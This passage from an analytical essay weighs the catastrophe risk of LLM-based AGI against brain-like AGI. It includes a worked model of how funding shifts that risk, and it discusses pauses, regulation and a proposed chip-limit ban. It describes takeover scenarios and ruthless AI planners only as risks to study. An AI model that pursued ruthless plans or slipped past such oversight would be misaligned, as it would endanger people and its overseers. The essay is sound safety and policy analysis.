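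Developers could also combine the two designs on purpose. Greenblatt expects this and thinks the change could be gradual. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he points out that benchmark scores didn't jump much when the field moved from agents like MuZero to LLMs. Byrnes finds it baffling to call that move small, since he thinks the two kinds of AI differ wildly in safety. Greenblatt replies that a change can be gradual and still matter for safety.

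The safety of a hybrid would depend on what the LLM did in it. If the LLM proposed actions and a learned value function chose among them, most proposals would resemble things people do. The planner would then have fewer ruthless plans to choose from, although it might still pick the worst one every time. If the LLM were only the world model and the planner came up with its own actions, the planner could use what the LLM had learned about kindness to predict how kind people act, but nothing would make it act that way itself. A developer who wanted the most capable agent might choose this second design anyway.

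The two routes might lead to the same place. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) discusses Chandra Sripada's suggestion that LLMs and people may converge on some of the same principles of intelligent thought. If they do, a company could arrive at brain-like AGI by improving its LLMs, since Byrnes's definition includes reinvented methods.

#### Language models as inventors

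LLM agents might also discover the brain's methods. Byrnes disagreed in 2025, comparing LLMs to earlier research aids such as search engines and programming libraries. That comparison now looks poor if Anthropic's 26% figure is even roughly right.

Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in brain research. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, asks what the proof means for a science that depends on experiments and data. A computer can check a proof, but testing a theory of the cortex may take months of work with living animals. Much of the search for a new kind of AI, however, takes place in small computer models, and agents could run thousands of those and score the results. The agents are therefore more likely to find a learning method that works than to show that the brain uses it, but developers don't need to know that to build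 the AI.

Byrnes predicts that LLM-based AGIs would invent the more dangerous kind, unless they turn out to be wiser than people and better at cooperating, which he doesn't particularly expect. This exception matters a great deal for the choice between routes, because an LLM that its owners could trust with research might warn them against building its successor, or work out a safe reward function first. The owners would still have to listen to it, even with competitors close behind.

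Bostrom feared that work on brain emulation would produce brain-like AI by accident, and work on LLMs could do the same. A funder who backs LLMs as the safer route may therefore delay brain-like AGI or speed it up.

### What extra funding would change

A simple model with invented numbers shows what a funder would have to believe to justify a push for brain-like AI. Suppose a large donation raises the chance that brain-like AI comes first by 5 percentage points but also brings powerful AI forward by three months. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the lost time adds a quarter of a point. The 5-point shift more than offsets this only if the risk of catastrophe is over 5 percentage points lower on the brain-like route than on the LLM route, since the shift reduces overall risk by one-twentieth of that difference.

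That calculation assumes that a world with LLMs never goes on to build brain-like AI. Suppose instead that half of the futures in which LLMs come first lead to brain-like AI anyway, and that those futures end up with the brain-like level of risk. Moving one of them to the brain-like route gains nothing. The donation now helps in only half the cases, so the brain-like route has to be 10 points safer. In general:

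change in risk = ct − d(1 − h)g

Here *c* is the risk added by each lost year, *t* is the number of years lost, *d* is the rise in the chance that brain-like AI comes first, *h* is the share of LLM futures that lead to brain-like AI anyway, and *g* is how much safer the brain-like route is. If *g* is 8 points, the donation lowers total risk by 0.15 points when *h* is 0 and raises it by 0.05 points when *h* is 0.5.

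The table varies one input at a time and shows how many points safer the brain-like route must be for the donation to do any good.

| Change to the example | No LLM futures lead to brain-like AI | Half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| The donation raises the chance by 1 point, not 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Powerful AI comes a year earlier, not three months | 20 | 40 |
| Powerful AI comes one month earlier | 1.7 | 3.3 |
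| Each lost year adds 3 points of risk | 15 | 30 |
| Each lost year adds 0.2 points of risk | 1 | 2 |

If a donation's two effects grow in proportion, its size doesn't change how much safer the brain-like route must be to justify it. Twice the money might shift the odds by 10 points and bring powerful AI forward by six months, but the brain-like route would still have to be 5 or 10 points safer. The field's neglect therefore can't justify a push by itself.

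The ratio between a push's effect on which kind of AI comes first and its effect on how soon powerful AI arrives matters more, and spillovers could make that ratio worse. If Astera published a discovery about continuous learning, an LLM company could use it to remove one of its models' main weaknesses. Powerful AI would then come sooner, with little change in which kind came first. But if LLMs are only two years from being transformative, a ten-year programme may have hardly any effect on the order or the date.

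If the brain-like route is 20 points riskier, the same donation raises total risk by 1.25 points, or by 0.75 points if half of LLM futures lead to brain-like AI anyway. The more likely brain-like AI is to arrive eventually, the less it matters which type comes first, whichever route is safer.

Two of the model's assumptions are open to challenge. Some people think that earlier AI could be safer because a rogue system would have fewer chips to use, which would make *c* negative. The model also ignores the risk that LLMs add in a future where both kinds of AI arrive. Skipping the LLM stage would reduce risk by more than the formula implies if that added risk is high, and by less if LLMs would help people prepare for brain-like AI.

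#### Spending on safety instead

Funders who follow differential technological development would change the order in which discoveries are made. They don't have to choose between LLMs and brain-like AI, because they can pay for safety work on either one before its abilities are developed.

We can use the same invented numbers to compare safety research on brain-like AI with a push toward building it. Suppose brain-like AI has a 20% chance of coming first, and half of the other 80% of futures lead to it anyway, so that it arrives in 60% of futures. Research that made it 1 percentage point safer would lower total risk by 0.6 points. For a push to lower risk by the same amount, the brain-like route would have to be 34 points safer than the LLM route.

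This works only if the safety research doesn't also speed up the dangerous part. Byrnes's division of the brain suggests a way to separate the two, since studying the hypothalamus could explain human drives without revealing how the cortex learns. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because a reward function that made an AI dependable would also make it easier to sell. If that brought powerful AI forward by a month, the loss would be less than a tenth of a point. The assumption that funding can produce the 1-point improvement at all is weaker, since Byrnes still has no reward function he trusts.

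### Whether anyone could slow it down

The public debate about slowing AI is mostly about LLM companies. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that nearly every safety discussion he sees is about whether AI will soon improve itself and whether to "pace the frontier" to prevent that. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which sets out what AI legislation should include. A law that covered only the most advanced models would miss a brain-like project while the project's results looked worse than an LLM's. Byrnes expects them to look worse until shortly before superintelligence.

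A law that did cover such a project would be hard to write, because much of the work consists of small experiments that researchers publish openly. Governments keep nuclear secrets out of public archives, but Byrnes can't imagine them doing the same with a paper about a toy model. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm. The algorithm spread anyway, and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

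Campaigns against LLMs might even help their rivals, as Byrnes fears, by making a replacement look like the safe choice. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says almost everyone he can think of who is working on a more powerful replacement already describes the work in safety-sounding terms. He expects them to win over government regulators too. His evidence is how researchers present their work, and he doesn't name a law or grant that a campaign has turned in their favour. Still, McCaleb's case for Astera does begin with the faults of LLMs.

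Byrnes understands why campaigners talk about LLMs. He imagines them replying that people had warned about AI in general terms since Alan Turing, 75 years earlier, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about a product they could see. He has no good answer to this. He still supports warnings that aren't tied to LLMs, though he expects them to delay AGI only slightly. A campaign could, for example, oppose any powerful AI whose goals its makers can't set or check, a standard that would apply to Astera as much as to OpenAI.

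A pause that covered only LLMs would give rival approaches more time to catch up, and some of the researchers and money would probably move to them. But it would also deprive their developers of better LLMs for writing code and slow the growth in the supply of chips. If brain-like AI is the more dangerous kind, the pause might lower the risk from the first transformative AI and raise the risk from the one after it.

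The field's small size makes it hard to regulate but may make it easier to influence, because a few people control much of its money. McCaleb could decide, without any government's approval, to fund work on motives before work on the cortex, or to keep some of the results private. Other groups would continue their work, so this would only gain time. Flourish's investors, who expect a return, would find it much harder to make the same decision.

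#### Stopping every route

Yudkowsky and Soares would halt work on both routes. They think that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone, so it hardly matters which kind comes first. In the model, if both routes carry a risk close to 100%, the gap *g* between them is close to zero. Only the lost time then counts, so a push towards either route does harm.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes an international ban that would reach further than most. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring, and publishing research on more efficient AI methods would be illegal. The chip limit would cover the thousand-chip training run that Carlsmith's middle figure implies and, narrowly, the ten-chip run that Byrnes expects. It wouldn't cover a single gaming card running for many months, which Byrnes thinks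 could be enough. In that case, the proposal would depend entirely on the publishing ban, the kind of rule Byrnes considers too unlikely to be worth discussing.

The case for a total halt is strongest for people who think that every route is probably fatal and that governments could enforce a ban for decades. Someone who puts the risk from LLMs at 5% would give up a great deal for less benefit. Partial enforcement would also be dangerous, because inspectors can find a giant data centre far more easily than a small experiment. A halt that closed the data centres but missed the experiments would leave brain-like AI as the only route still being developed.
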